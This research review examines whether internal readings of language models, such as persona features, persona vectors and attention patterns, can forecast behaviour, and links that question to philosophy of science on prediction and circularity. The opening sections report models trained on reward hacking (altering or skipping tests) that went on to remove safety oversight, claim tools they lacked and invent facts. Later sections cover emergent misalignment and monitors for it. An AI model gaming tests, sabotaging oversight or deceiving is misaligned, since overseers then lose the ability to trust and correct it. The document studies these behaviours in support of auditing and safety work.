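Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that did this, for example by changing or skipping the tests that the code was supposed to pass. They fine-tuned another copy on honest attempts. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active in the model trained on reward hacking than in the copy trained on honest attempts, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

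The cheating model also did worse on three other tests. It was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, to remove safety oversight while pursuing another goal, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended. Wang and colleagues call the feature's raised activation "suggestive evidence" of an early warning.

This comes nearer to a novel prediction than the 5% result. The researchers had chosen the feature using other models and other kinds of misbehaviour, and here the same unsteered model showed both higher activation of the feature and the new behaviour. But they ran the extra tests because they suspected that cheating would generalise, not because the feature had become more active, and they made no forecast from that increase. Someone who knew only that the model had learned to cheat might also have expected it to deceive.

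When the researchers steered GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, it sabotaged oversight and invented facts more often, but its tool-deception score did not rise. A forecast based on this steering would therefore have been right about two of the three tests and missed the increase in tool deception. Steering with a "deception" feature did raise the tool-deception score, but the researchers found that feature by searching those active on these three tests, so the result is an accommodation rather than a prediction.

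### Searching without the misalignment test

An auditor who doesn't know how a model misbehaves won't have 44 prompts that elicit the misbehaviour, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning set instead. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the other six features fell out of the top 1,000.

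An auditor could read 58 labels in an afternoon, and might well become suspicious on finding one for the speech of villains. But the researchers already knew which features to look for, and they used the same nine misaligned models as before. They also say they don't know how well the next step, finding which features cause misbehaviour, would work without the misalignment test. A stronger experiment would include some harmless models, give such lists to people who didn't know how the models were trained, and ask those people to write down how each model would behave.

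Wang and colleagues describe their study as a "relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could easily recognise it, and it appeared without much sampling. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so features related to misalignment were likely to be among those that changed most. Longer and more varied training might require different tools. They leave it to future research to determine whether the method can identify misalignment before it appears.

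### Persona vectors and projection difference

A more direct way to forecast behaviour is to examine a dataset before training a model on it. Wang and colleagues measured whether steering a model towards the toxic persona made a dataset's answers more probable. Averaged over 6,000 prompts, this measure distinguished incorrect from correct advice with a score of 0.91 out of 1. That score doesn't show how well the measure predicts the behaviour of a model trained on the advice.

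Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method for predicting the behaviour itself. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait. Researchers give an automated system a description of a trait, such as "evil", and it writes some prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The model answers under both, and a judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show what they should. In the notation of Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the vector at a given layer is

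v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻,

where h̄⁺ is the average activation over answers that show the trait and h̄⁻ is the average over answers that show its opposite. Anthropic mainly studied evil, hallucination and sycophancy, which means insincere flattery, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

To forecast the effect of a dataset, the researchers compare its answers with the ones the model would have given anyway. Suppose the dataset has n prompts. For each prompt xᵢ, let yᵢ be the answer in the dataset, y′ᵢ the model's own answer before training, and a(x, y) the average activation over an answer. The projection difference is

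ΔP = (1/n) × Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, y′ᵢ)] · v/‖v‖.

The projection difference measures how much further the dataset's answers lie in the direction of the trait than the model's own answers to the same questions. Subtracting the model's average removes the effect of the subject. For example, answers about crime novels might average 5 along the evil direction because they mention murder. If the model's own answers average 4.5, the difference is 0.5, and training on the dataset should not make the model much more evil. If they average 1, the difference is 4, and training may make it more evil.

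This design avoids most of the circularity in the search for the toxic persona. The researchers build the vector without using a misaligned model, and they can make the forecast before the fine-tuned model exists. The forecast is also about how that model will behave without steering.

Anthropic says the method "does a good job" of predicting which of its training sets would induce which traits. But it wrote those sets to induce the traits, so someone who read them could probably have made many of the same predictions. A test on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, gives stronger evidence. The researchers fine-tuned models on samples with high projection differences, samples with low ones, or random samples. Models trained on the high samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random samples, and models trained on the low samples usually showed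 less. The pattern held even after a language model filtered out conversations that openly displayed the trait.

That last step tests the vector against a black-box method, since that method had already found the openly bad examples and the vector still predicted something about the rest. Unexpectedly, requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. But the comparison was between extreme samples, so it shows only that the method can rank data, not how accurately it would forecast the effect of an ordinary dataset.

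Reading the training data more carefully may also provide a stronger baseline than the filter. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecaster that does not use the target model's internals. An AI auditor reads the training data and rates how strongly it pushes towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often each kind usually appears and how often the target model already shows it. On models and datasets not used to train it, the forecaster scored 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked for a forecast directly. The outcomes were answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in open conversation.

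In designing this black-box forecaster, Chen and colleagues cite the persona studies as a reason to measure a dataset's strongest push towards any misbehaviour, even one unrelated to its subject. This measure correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds of misbehaviour that appeared after fine-tuning, and their statistical model relies heavily on it. An internal finding can therefore improve forecasts even when nobody examines the target model's activations. But once black-box forecasters use that finding, further readings of activations have to beat a better baseline.

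### Later forecasts, successful and failed

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, from four open models before fine-tuning. They then tracked how far each model moved along these directions during training. They fitted a rule on four datasets to estimate the rate of misalignment from these movements, and tested this monitor on three datasets they had not used to build it.

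The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved stages of training) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, it detected the problem no later than the behavioural test did. One of the new datasets consisted of number sequences designed to cause misalignment, but it didn't misalign these models, so a prediction based on the dataset's purpose would have been wrong.

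Nghiem and colleagues estimate a checkpoint's misalignment from activations at that same checkpoint. The monitor is therefore mostly a way to measure current misalignment with less effort, and "no later than" includes alarms that came at the same time as the behaviour. They also found that a single number can be misleading. Two fine-tuned Llama models had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Only the full set of seven traits distinguished them. The toxic persona feature is also a single number, so it may have the same weakness.

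*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., August 2026) repeated the OpenAI search on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active after misaligned fine-tuning, and features for refusal became less active. The researchers chose 126 features, mainly by their labels, and steered the models with them. Twenty-five produced coherent misalignment. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

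The researchers also steered with features picked at random from those that had risen most. In the three models for which they give averages, the random features produced misalignment in 0.06% to 0.20% of answers, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. The labels therefore predicted steering results that the researchers had not yet seen. How far a feature had risen did not predict how strongly it steered, which matters for an early warning based on feature 10 because that warning depends on how far the feature rises.

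Another of their predictions failed. They reasoned that if certain web documents strongly activate a persona feature, training on those documents might reactivate the feature and make the model misaligned. From a million documents, they collected the 1,000 that most activated each of 23 features. Fine-tuning on these increased the intended feature's activation in 21 of the 23 cases. But when they tried to cause misalignment with the documents for three of the features, they failed. Even after they turned the documents into questions and answers, at most 4.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, and in that case almost a third of its answers were incoherent.

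The content of the documents still had some effect. GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by them, and after training on these, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time. With the same training setting, the rate was 4.0% when the new examples were based on random documents. A rise in a persona feature is therefore not enough to predict misalignment, because the form of the training data also matters. Vetter and colleagues don't know whether the difference comes from the question-and-answer format or from something about text written by a language model.

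*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a forecast that succeeded on one measure and failed on another. Betley's team had found that training on insecure code causes much less misalignment when the prompts present the code as material for a security course. Before training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version, Nadaf calculated how the first step of fine-tuning would change the probabilities of prepared aligned and misaligned answers to unrelated questions. By this calculation, the first step on ordinary insecure code would favour the misaligned answers more than the first step on the security-course version would.

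This reading correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how the probabilities changed over up to 375 training steps, although much of the correlation arises because some questions are easier to shift than others. The ranking did not hold when the trained models wrote their own answers. Models trained on ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. A first step on harmless chat also favoured the misaligned answers more than a first step on insecure code did, so the reading would have given a false alarm for the chat data.

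Nadaf had more success with control than with forecasting. Removing a small set of persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Nadaf had extracted these directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so the effects are strong evidence that they influence misalignment. However, removing them stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour as well as from becoming more broadly misaligned.

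Some models may never develop emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training earlier usually avoided it. Vetter and colleagues, using different data, produced emergent misalignment in all four of their models. A forecast therefore has to account for the model and the length of training as well as the dataset.

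### One persona, several features, or a collapse

The toxic persona is at most part of the explanation. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The feature that fell furthest is normally active at the start of every assistant reply. Restoring it by steering reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. But suppressing such features in the original model often had little effect, so their loss alone does not seem to cause much misalignment. OpenAI calls these features protective, in contrast to the persona features that drive misalignment.

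These changes may share a mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads involved in misalignment in several fine-tuned models and found that three of the top five locations were the same in every model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors in the open model OLMo-3 7B form within the first 0.22% of its initial training, and that these early vectors can still steer the finished chatbot. This fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already has.

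In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and repeated each question ten times. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

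The answers also became less consistent. After training on insecure code, the highest and lowest ratings for the same character and question differed by at least four points on a 0-to-5 scale in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two after training on secure code. GPT-4o could still follow the instructions, since it made no errors on a simple lookup task with the same response format. After training on insecure code, a large Qwen model's activations for different characters also varied in fewer independent ways, most clearly in the last layers.

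Costa and Vicente argue that the toxic persona feature could reflect either a villain the model has adopted or a failure to maintain any coherent character. When they asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code kept those ratings high, which one would not expect if they had simply adopted one of these characters. But a measure of consistency fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code, compared with 75% after insecure code, so ordinary fine-tuning explains much of the inconsistency. The evidence from activations comes from one training run for each kind of code.

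They also cite a rival predictor from Mingxuan Li and colleagues, who found that distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts harmful responses afterwards. Asking a model to play an evil persona produced a different pattern, which is evidence against the idea that the model switches to a generally evil character.

The persona and collapse accounts lead to different forecasts. If fine-tuning makes the model adopt a villain persona, it should behave in a new situation much as that villain would. If its characters have become confused with one another, its behaviour should be more erratic, and knowing that a villain feature is active would help less in predicting any particular answer. Both changes can happen together, so Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment to separate them. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it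 to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character. If the assistant still became malicious while its other characters stayed distinct, it could have adopted a bad persona without a collapse.

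## Whether the prediction confirms an indicator or a mechanism

A correct prediction can support two different claims about an internal reading. The weaker claim is that the reading is a reliable indicator, meaning that it accompanies the behaviour closely enough to forecast it. The stronger claim is that the reading describes the mechanism by which the model produces the behaviour. For example, geneticists have linked red hair to how well painkillers work, so a doctor could use a patient's hair colour to help predict whether a dose will be enough, but dyeing the hair would not change the drug's effect. The evidence so far supports persona vectors mainly as indicators, since they can be used to forecast how training on a dataset will change a model but don't show how training produces that change.

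Two studies from 2025 used readings of a model's internals to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the best predictors were the parts of the model that helped produce its answers. In the other, researchers predicted the behaviour well from internal patterns that it did not seem to depend on.

### Checking answers to unfamiliar prompts

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks: picking out a name from a sentence, judging whether a price falls within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. They then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the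 currency symbol or the wording, and chose changes that made the model less accurate. For example, rewording the name task cut accuracy from 98% to 71%.

The researchers took the mechanism for each task from earlier work. In the name task, the model should complete a prompt such as "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to" with the name that appears only once. According to the earlier work, the model determines whether that name came first or second in the pair, then gives the name in that position.

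To find where the model represents the position, Huang and colleagues searched for directions that they could copy from one prompt to another with the right effect on the answer. If the rows of a matrix Q are these directions, the altered activation is

r = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source,

where r_source comes from the prompt that supplies the position and r_base from the prompt that receives it. Everything outside the chosen directions stays as it was in the receiving prompt.

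Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses this swap to check an answer to a new prompt. Suppose the new prompt contains Chinese names, and the correct position is "first". The researchers copy the position from this prompt into 20 ordinary prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the model represented "first" clearly, it should give the first name in all 20, even where the second name was originally correct. If it does so in 19, the score is 0.95, and they predict that its answer to the new prompt is probably right.

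Their other method, value probing, takes less compute. They train a linear classifier to read the position from the same directions, and use its confidence as the score. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.98, the model has probably represented the position clearly. If it gives 0.55, the activation lies near the boundary between the two positions, and the model's answer is more likely to be wrong.

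Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common baselines. The first was the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which doesn't require reading the model's internals. The second was a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using activations at the last token of the prompt, without regard to how the model solves the task. They measured each method by its AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC-ROC of 0.5.

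The baselines did well on familiar prompts. On the price task, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the researchers changed the currency symbol, counterfactual simulation still scored 0.856, but the probe fell to 0.627 and the model's own confidence scored at most 0.631. With Chinese names in the name task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, confidence 0.767 and the probe 0.607. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 unfamiliar settings, while value probing was usually worse.

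An experiment with the country task shows the same pattern more gradually. The prompt began with two example cities from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, the model was 89% accurate, and its confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93 at predicting whether it was correct. With cities from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best score for confidence fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

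Huang and colleagues explain this by whether the model uses a feature to produce its answer. Many features correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts, but some do so only because of peculiarities of those prompts, and the correlation can disappear when the prompts change. A feature that is necessary for the model to answer correctly should still predict correctness on new prompts, as long as the model solves the task the same way.

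However, some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. An ordinary right-or-wrong probe scored only 0.693 with the new currency symbol, even though it was trained on the causal directions.

In the name task, Huang and colleagues infer the expected position from either the new prompt or the model's answer. Anyone who infers it from the prompt already knows the right answer and could compare it with what the model wrote. In that case, the near-perfect score is good evidence that the model's errors come from misrepresenting the position, but it is less impressive as a forecast.

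The study gives more support to the proposed mechanisms than an ordinary probe could, because it tests whether the internal steps that produced correct answers on familiar prompts also accompany correct answers on new ones. But an account that leaves out most of what the model does can still predict well. For the exam questions, the researchers knew only how the model selects an option from a list, and nothing about how it answers questions on algebra or international law. Counterfactual simulation still scored 0.810 when they added a misleading fifth option, compared with 0.770 for confidence.

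### Attention patterns that predict a rule

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared many small models instead of many prompts. They trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

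The rules give different results for the string "())(". It has two brackets of each kind, so it passes the counting rule, but its third character closes a bracket that was never opened. The training data contained no such strings, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy on data like its training data. The models' past outputs therefore gave almost no clue to which rule each model would follow on 1,000 strings of this new kind.

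Li and colleagues looked for an attention pattern that would indicate whether a model follows the nesting rule on new strings. They checked whether a head, at the end of each string, gave consistently more or consistently less attention to the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. They called a head hierarchical if it separated these positions from the others in at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the rule on the new strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no hierarchical head.

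This prediction meets the earlier checklist's standard for novelty about as fully as a prediction could, since it concerns unmodified models' outputs on a kind of input they had never seen. But when the researchers tested predictors on models held out at random, the presence of a hierarchical head scored 0.85, while a baseline using only the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, which discourages large weights, scored 0.95. When the held-out models had a combination of layers and weight decay that the predictors had not seen, the baseline fell to 0.54, while the presence of a hierarchical head still scored 0.73.

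A third predictor used 15 numbers summarising where the heads attended, without reference to nesting. It scored slightly higher than the predictor based on the hierarchical heads in both tests, at 0.88 and 0.75. The activations therefore contained information about the rule that could be extracted without the researchers' interpretation of the heads.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads helped to produce the behaviour. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which removed the patterns. Models with heads that had attended to the violations in the new strings became worse at following the nesting rule, as expected. Other heads, which the researchers call sign-matching, had attended to the positions without violations. Models with these heads became better at following the rule, although the heads were just as strongly associated with following it. Sign-matching heads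 seem to have interfered with the behaviour they predicted.

This result depends on how the heads are classified. Li and colleagues sorted them by what they did on the new strings, but a forecaster would have only the familiar ones. When they sorted the heads by what they did on familiar strings, removing the patterns tended to reduce nesting for both types. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. The finding is good evidence that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it, but weaker evidence that the heads used for the forecast usually did both.

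The researchers also studied 79 models that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front always gave the right result. New sentences such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" distinguish the two rules, because moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Models in which an early attention head attended strongly to the main auxiliary were more likely to get such sentences right, and the strength of this attention predicted which rule held-out models followed with a score of 0.76. Disabling those heads changed the models' accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

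Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why sign-matching heads might predict the nesting rule even if the rule doesn't depend on them. The heads may be side effects of learning the rule, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. If they are side effects, the training that gave a model the rule also gave it the head, much as the same genes can affect both hair colour and the response to a drug.

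This may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Huang and colleagues compared different prompts within one model, where a feature the model doesn't use can easily stop correlating with the answer. Li and colleagues compared models trained in similar ways, so a side effect could stay correlated with a rule. If so, the heads should become less reliable when the training changes, and their score did fall from 0.85 to 0.73 on unseen training settings.

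In Li and colleagues' experiment, the successful forecast could not show which heads implemented the rule. Nesting on the new strings would be expected whether a head helped implement the rule or was a side effect of learning it. The researchers also removed the attention pattern, which should have a different effect in each case.

### False theories that predicted well

The same problem arises in the dispute over scientific realism, the view that well-supported theories are at least approximately true. Realists argue that it would be a miracle if a theory kept making successful novel predictions without being at least roughly right. Their critics point to false theories that made such predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ptolemaic astronomy, key claims in Johannes Kepler's *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596), and assumptions that John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier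 used to predict the existence and position of Neptune.

Kepler, for example, believed that planets naturally tend to rest, and that the Sun pushes them around with a force that weakens with distance. From this he inferred that the Sun spins and that planets move fastest when closest to it. Both predictions are correct, but planets have no tendency to rest and the Sun does not push them along their orbits.

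Many realists now defend only parts of theories. On their view, a successful prediction confirms only the assumptions that scientists used to derive it. Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, argues that this does not save realism, because some of the assumptions used in famous predictions were false. Kepler, for example, derived his predictions using the false assumption that a force pushes the planets around the sun.

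Mario Alai, who proposed functional novelty, answers in *The historical challenge to realism and essential deployment* that only essential assumptions deserve credit. He appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should assume no more than it needs. Kepler's prediction about speed, for instance, may need only the weaker assumption that the Sun affects a planet's motion more strongly when the planet is closer. Physicists kept that assumption after they rejected Kepler's pushing force.

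This reply is plausible, but it is much easier to apply once people know which parts of a theory were false. Gauvain Leconte concludes more cautiously that a successful prediction shows that some part of the theory is true, but not which part.

Researchers can at least ask which claims their prediction depended on. The "@@" test in the line-breaking study depended on the claim that certain heads attend to that string, but not on the full account of how several heads build up a character count. Similarly, Li and colleagues' forecast depended only on the claim that models with certain attention patterns tend to have learned the nesting rule. Its success therefore gives little support to the claim that those patterns implement the rule.

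### Why several mechanisms can fit

Even when researchers know which part of an account led to a prediction, a different mechanism might have led to the same one. Sparse autoencoders can produce such alternatives because, as Hu and colleagues point out, they do not break activations down in a unique way. When a model reads about a red square, one autoencoder might represent the activation as a "red" feature plus a "square" feature, while another uses a single "red square" feature. Both can rebuild the activation exactly, and both can support the prediction that the model will treat red squares differently from blue ones. But only the first suggests that the model handles colour and shape separately.

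Hu and colleagues report that individual features can change from one autoencoder to another, while the subspaces they occupy (the sets of directions they jointly cover) remain reproducible. A claim about a subspace may therefore be safer than one about a particular feature, though it is less specific about how the model works.

Circuits can be ambiguous too. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that proposed mechanisms for the same model on the same algorithmic task. Each explanation appeared valid, but they were inconsistent with each other.

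Interventions narrow the possibilities, but they can leave a part's role unclear. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its singing at once. Permanently destroying the region also disrupts singing, but the song later recovers. The temporary experiment alone would suggest that the finch needs the region to sing, but much of the effect comes from disturbing other regions that receive its signals.

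In language models too, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss when researchers disable an attention head, and the amount varies with the input. A small effect from disabling a head is therefore weak evidence that the head is unimportant. This applies to the heads that predicted how models form questions, since other components may have compensated when Li and colleagues disabled them.

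The bracket experiments also show that an intervention on familiar data can be misleading. Forcing the heads to spread their attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, which on its own would suggest that their attention patterns hardly matter. But the same intervention had substantial effects on the new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

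Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, and which later quantities should change or stay the same. An experiment on mice shows why this helps. Before a mouse moves, activity in a region on each side of its brain predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both sides might maintain it redundantly, or the two sides might be able to maintain it only together.

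When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse was due to move. The results suggest that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Activity on one side could have predicted the movement equally well under all three accounts, so only the pattern of disruption and recovery could distinguish the accounts.

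### Prediction among other merits

If several mechanisms survive these tests, researchers need other reasons to prefer one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a framework of explanatory virtues, which are features that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish accuracy from fruitfulness. Accuracy, P(x_T | E), is how well an explanation E accommodates the data x_T it was fitted to. Fruitfulness, P(x_I | E), is how well E predicts data x_I that was unavailable when someone devised E.

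Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank fruitfulness among the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations, along with simplicity and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve the balance between its fit and its complexity, which they write as

log P(x_T | E) − k(E),

where k measures complexity. They borrow an example about the seasons from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. One could replace the characters or their motives without changing what the myth predicts. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis leaves no such freedom, and it also correctly implies that the hemispheres have opposite seasons.

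Their scoring guide gives an explanation method partial credit for fruitfulness if it rewards predictions about more data of the same kind. To get full credit, the method must reward explanations that predict new phenomena, even on test data chosen to make them fail.

But Ayonrinde and Jaburi require any mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable and to describe a chain of causes before they compare its other virtues, so predictive success cannot make up for failing either requirement. Their example is predicting ice cream sales from shark attacks. Both may rise in hot weather, so the forecast could be accurate without explaining the sales. By this standard, the attention patterns in the bracket models do not explain the nesting rule, however well they predict it.

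Li and colleagues have a different aim, which they call instrumentalist. They judge a scientific idea by whether it predicts observations, and they are content if an internal pattern reveals which rule a model follows. This is reasonable, and they don't claim to have found the mechanism. The disagreement becomes a problem only when someone uses a result that meets the instrumentalist standard to support a causal claim.

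The framework is less helpful when two mechanisms predict the same new data equally well, because they are then equally fruitful and the choice depends largely on which is simpler and harder to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to measure simplicity in interpretability. It is also doubtful that the simplest account of a trained network is usually the true one, since training rewards good outputs and can leave behind components that do nothing useful. In the bracket models, the simplest explanation would have been that heads which track nesting help the model apply the nesting rule, but this was wrong for some heads.

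### When an indicator is enough

Many practical uses of an indicator don't require knowing the mechanism. A company that can check only 5% of a model's answers by hand can use an indicator to choose which ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that people who build benchmarks could similarly concentrate on the answers most likely to be wrong. A developer choosing among several trained copies of a model could use an indicator to pick the ones most likely to follow the intended rule. In each case, the indicator only has to rank answers or models better than other available methods do, and people can measure how well it does.

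Researchers have to test an indicator under conditions like those in which they will use it. The probe that scored 0.955 on prices in dollars would have been unreliable if the currency symbol had changed. Knowing the mechanism gives researchers some basis for judging which changes matter. If they know that a model compares a price with an upper and a lower limit, they can ask whether a new format would interfere with either comparison. If they have only a correlation, they have to test the indicator on the new format.

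An indicator is also not enough for someone who wants to change the behaviour. A developer who noticed that sign-matching heads accompany the nesting rule might try to strengthen them, but this could make the model follow the rule less often. Training a model to produce a better reading is similarly risky, because the reading could improve while the behaviour stays the same.

The most demanding use of an internal finding is to show that a model will not do something, especially in situations that nobody can test. An indicator may have worked in every case so far because the same training produced both the reading and the behaviour, and new training could change one without the other. To rule the behaviour out, researchers would need to know what produces it and whether the model could produce it in any other way. Neither study attempted this, and a correct prediction about one way of producing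 a behaviour is little evidence about the others.

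## Whether a successful prediction breaks the circle

Even the modest claim that an internal reading is a reliable indicator needs evidence, and that evidence is usually behaviour. This creates the risk of circular validation. The argument that a successful prediction avoids it has five premises:

1. The researchers settled on the internal claim without using the behaviour it predicts.
2. Someone who knew only the model's past inputs and outputs would have thought that behaviour unlikely.
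3. The researchers scored the result with a measure that they had not used to find the feature.
4. They counted the predictions that failed.
5. The success bears on the claim they want to support.

If all five are true, the success is new evidence that the reading is reliable, and the reading can then add something to the results of behavioural tests. But this argument matters only if there is a circle to break, and at least one philosopher has given good reasons to doubt that there is always one.

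### Angry Neptune

Popper thought an explanation was nearly circular if the only evidence for it was the fact it explained. *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* (Bamford, 1989) examines a conversation Popper invented to show this. One person asks why the sea is so rough, and another answers that the god Neptune is very angry. When the first asks for evidence of Neptune's anger, the second points to the rough sea.

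An explanation of a language model's behaviour can be circular. Someone might say that the model gave a false answer because its deception feature was active, and then justify calling it a deception feature by noting that it is active when the model gives false answers.

Bamford replies that this is not a circular proof, in which someone uses one statement to support a second, having already used the second to support the first. In Popper's conversation, the rough sea supports the claim that Neptune is angry, but nobody uses Neptune's anger to prove that the sea is rough, which both people can see. The anger is meant to explain the waves, which is different from proving that they exist. Bamford adds that if the correct explanation replaced Neptune's anger, Popper would still have to call the conversation almost circular.

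Bamford gives the example of a kitchen strewn with broken china, which he explains by Narelle's recent fit of anger. If the china were the only sign that she had been angry, the explanation would be weak but not circular.

By the same reasoning, a researcher can use false answers as evidence that a feature represents deception and use the feature to explain those answers. She goes wrong only if she then cites the feature as further evidence that the answers were false. Each claim would support the other, which is a circular proof by Bamford's definition.

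Developers usually cite an internal reading to support a more general claim, such as that a model is honest, so their argument is rarely this tightly circular. Their problem is more like that of a detective who hears the same story from a witness and the witness's brother. The brother's statement adds almost nothing if he only heard the story from the witness, but it adds something if he saw part of the event himself. The detective can find out by asking him about a detail the witness never mentioned. Using an internal reading to predict behaviour that developers haven't yet seen tests the reading in a similar way.

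### Settling the claim first

Bamford also rejects the rule that seems to underlie the first premise, which is that a scientist who uses a fact to construct a theory cannot also use it to support the theory. Two of Popper's followers, Gerard Radnitzky and Gunnar Andersson, put this rule as "a fact cannot be used twice".

Bamford objects to this by imagining a hypothesis that explains two facts. A scientist who knows only the first fact could propose the hypothesis to explain it, then test the hypothesis by checking the second. A scientist who knows only the second could do the reverse. Both would end up with the same hypothesis and the same two facts, but the rule would let each count as evidence only the fact they learned last. Bamford calls this "pure psychologism", because it makes the evidence depend on what was in someone's mind.

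He is right that the order alone makes no difference. But his example has only one hypothesis, which stays the same whichever fact comes first. OpenAI's search for misalignment features, by contrast, would have led to different features if the behaviour had been different. The first premise is needed because researchers have this freedom to choose, and the order of events is often an outsider's only clue to how much freedom they had.

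The engineer who studied late deliveries could use Bamford's swap as a test. She found her deadline feature in conversations about deliveries and used it to predict refunds. A colleague who hasn't seen her work could start from refunds and search for the feature that best explains them. If the colleague finds the same feature, the order matters much less.

It is harder to be sure that the predicted behaviour did not influence the claim unnoticed, especially now that AI agents do some of the interpreting. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent called HyVE that examines each component of a circuit, proposes what it does and runs experiments to check. Because they were concerned that an agent might recall published findings about a well-known circuit instead of working them out, they tested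 HyVE on 84 small circuits whose workings they already knew from the programs behind them, and left out two tasks based on a famous circuit.

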